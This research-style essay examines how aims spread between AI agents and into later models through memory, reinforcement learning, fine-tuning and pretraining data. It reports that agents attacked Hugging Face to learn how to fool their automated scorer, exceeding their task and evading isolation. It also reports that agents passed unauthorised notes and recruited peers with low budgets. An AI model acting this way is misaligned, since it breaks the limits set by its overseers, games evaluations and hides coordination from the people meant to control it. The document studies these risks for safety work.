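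A warning may help less when the message contains no visible idea. *Thought Virus* (2026), by Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, examined this case. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless discussions containing specially selected tokens biased the participating agents' animal preferences. Like the effect of the number 23 on Qwen's preference for cats, this is a counterpart of subliminal learning in which the model's parameters stay fixed, and it shows a change only in stated preferences.

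### Shared aims in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The research organisation METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

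Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so even before they communicated, they shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In a summary of the investigation published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

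Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the group. This is closer to pursuing a goal than anything in the coding experiment, because the agents stood to lose a passing score. But they may have had little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others with little of their budget left, and one argued that its target had already lost its chance of a passing score. An agent in that position gives up little by helping, so its choice is weaker evidence of how much it values the group.

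### Ways back into training

In one *Mind Viruses* run about AI welfare, a Gemini agent told another that their ideas would survive in future training data: "We are seeding the next generation of models". Nobody trained a model on that conversation, but text from agents could reach a later model in several ways.

Saved memory is the most direct way for a message to affect later behaviour, as the experiment with instruction files shows. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, and deleting the file removes the influence. It matters for training mainly because an agent that reads the same claim in every session will produce more text repeating it, and a developer might later collect that text.

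Messages between agents can affect reinforcement learning even if nobody collects them as training data. If an agent earns a high score with the help of another agent's note, training makes everything the agent did in that rollout more probable, including reading the note and perhaps leaving one of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents were already leaving each other notes during training in May. Unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

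OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from tasks on which agents were allowed to work together. It also lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. But an increase in the behaviour during one run doesn't show that the messages caused it, since the agents may have been getting better at exploring their surroundings in general. A second run with the channel closed would help separate the two explanations. Even if the messages did cause the increase, the model might have learned a habit of communicating rather than any particular aim in the messages. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

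A developer can also fine-tune a model on logs of agents' work. In the owl experiment and Google DeepMind's work on wanted traits, student models acquired traits that came from a teacher's system prompt without seeing that prompt. If a message from another agent changes what an agent writes in the same way a system prompt does, training on that writing should have a similar effect.

The developer's choice of logs would affect which aims are passed on. A filter that keeps only conversations in which the agent completed its task would probably remove those in which Gemini agents gave up coding to write manifestos. But it would let through a shopping assistant that repeats a seller's claim about Brand A and otherwise gives good advice. Deleting every conversation that mentions the claim might not be enough either, because hereditary traits have survived similar filters.

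### Adding text about AI to pretraining

Agents' messages may also end up on web pages that developers later scrape for pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI can influence a model during pretraining. They compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For two of the models, they added documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1 percent of the training data. The AI behaved well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's.

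Other language models wrote these documents in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories. The researchers trained another model on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI, including fiction about hostile machines.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had based the added documents on 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents:

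| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Judged by the article questions alone, the last result might reflect little more than memorised answers, because each question had about 2,800 matching documents in which the AI behaved well. The textbook questions make this less likely. They also show that the documents about bad behaviour had no measurable effect beyond the situations they covered.

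Later training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same SFT and DPO, then tested them with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, and the model given added documents about good behaviour did so in 9 percent. The model given added documents about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary web text, perhaps because early exposure made bad behaviour easier to correct later. But when the researchers added documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect could last through later training.

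Timing also affected how much text was needed. With 500 million tokens about good behaviour added during the last 1 percent of pretraining, the final model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time. Adding about eleven times as much text throughout pretraining resulted in a rate of 13.2 percent.

These results suggest that the effect of text from misbehaving agents on the next model depends on how much text about good behaviour accompanies it. On the article questions, documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points, while a similar number about good behaviour lowered them by 36. If each effect were proportional to the number of documents and the two added up, it would take six documents about bad behaviour to cancel one about good behaviour. No model in the study trained on both sets, so the real ratio could be quite different.

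The questions measure stated preferences, because the models only picked an answer and never had to act. The researchers chose this simple test because models of this size can't carry out long tasks with tools. They also trained only one model for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### From one agent's message to the next model

For an aim to pass from one running agent to a later model and then spread further, several things have to happen in turn. The evidence for each is uneven:

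| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent adopts an aim from another agent's messages | Shown in experiments, for some models and some ideas |
| The aim outlasts the conversation | Shown for agents that keep files between sessions |
| Training on the agent's text passes the aim to a model that never saw the messages | Shown for traits caused by system prompts, inferred for messages |
| Text about AI on the web changes a model during pretraining | Shown for stated preferences, with documents written for the purpose |
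| Agents' own messages have the same effect on pretraining | Inferred |
| The new model passes the aim on to other agents | Inferred |

Messages between agents may be too little text to have much effect in pretraining. Even if each of the 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face incident had contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 70 million tokens, a seventh of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues added. Larger models also train on much more data, and it isn't known whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters more. But other websites could copy and discuss the messages, which would add to the total.

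The form of the text could matter too. The added documents described an AI's choice and explained why it had rejected the alternative. A log of agents' messages may contain no such explanation, and the original idea may be lost after several retellings. A model trained on the log could learn to pass messages on without learning what the first agent wanted.

Papadopoulos and colleagues leave the possibility of such a loop through training data to future work. Their existing set-up would allow a fairly direct test with a harmless idea such as concern for whales. Researchers could collect text from agents that had adopted the idea from messages, remove the messages themselves, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on what remains. A control student would train on text from agents that had received messages about something else. If only the first student mentioned whales in unrelated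 work, the idea would have passed from a message into a model's parameters. Researchers could then place that student among new agents, with no instruction to spread anything, and see whether it passes the idea on.
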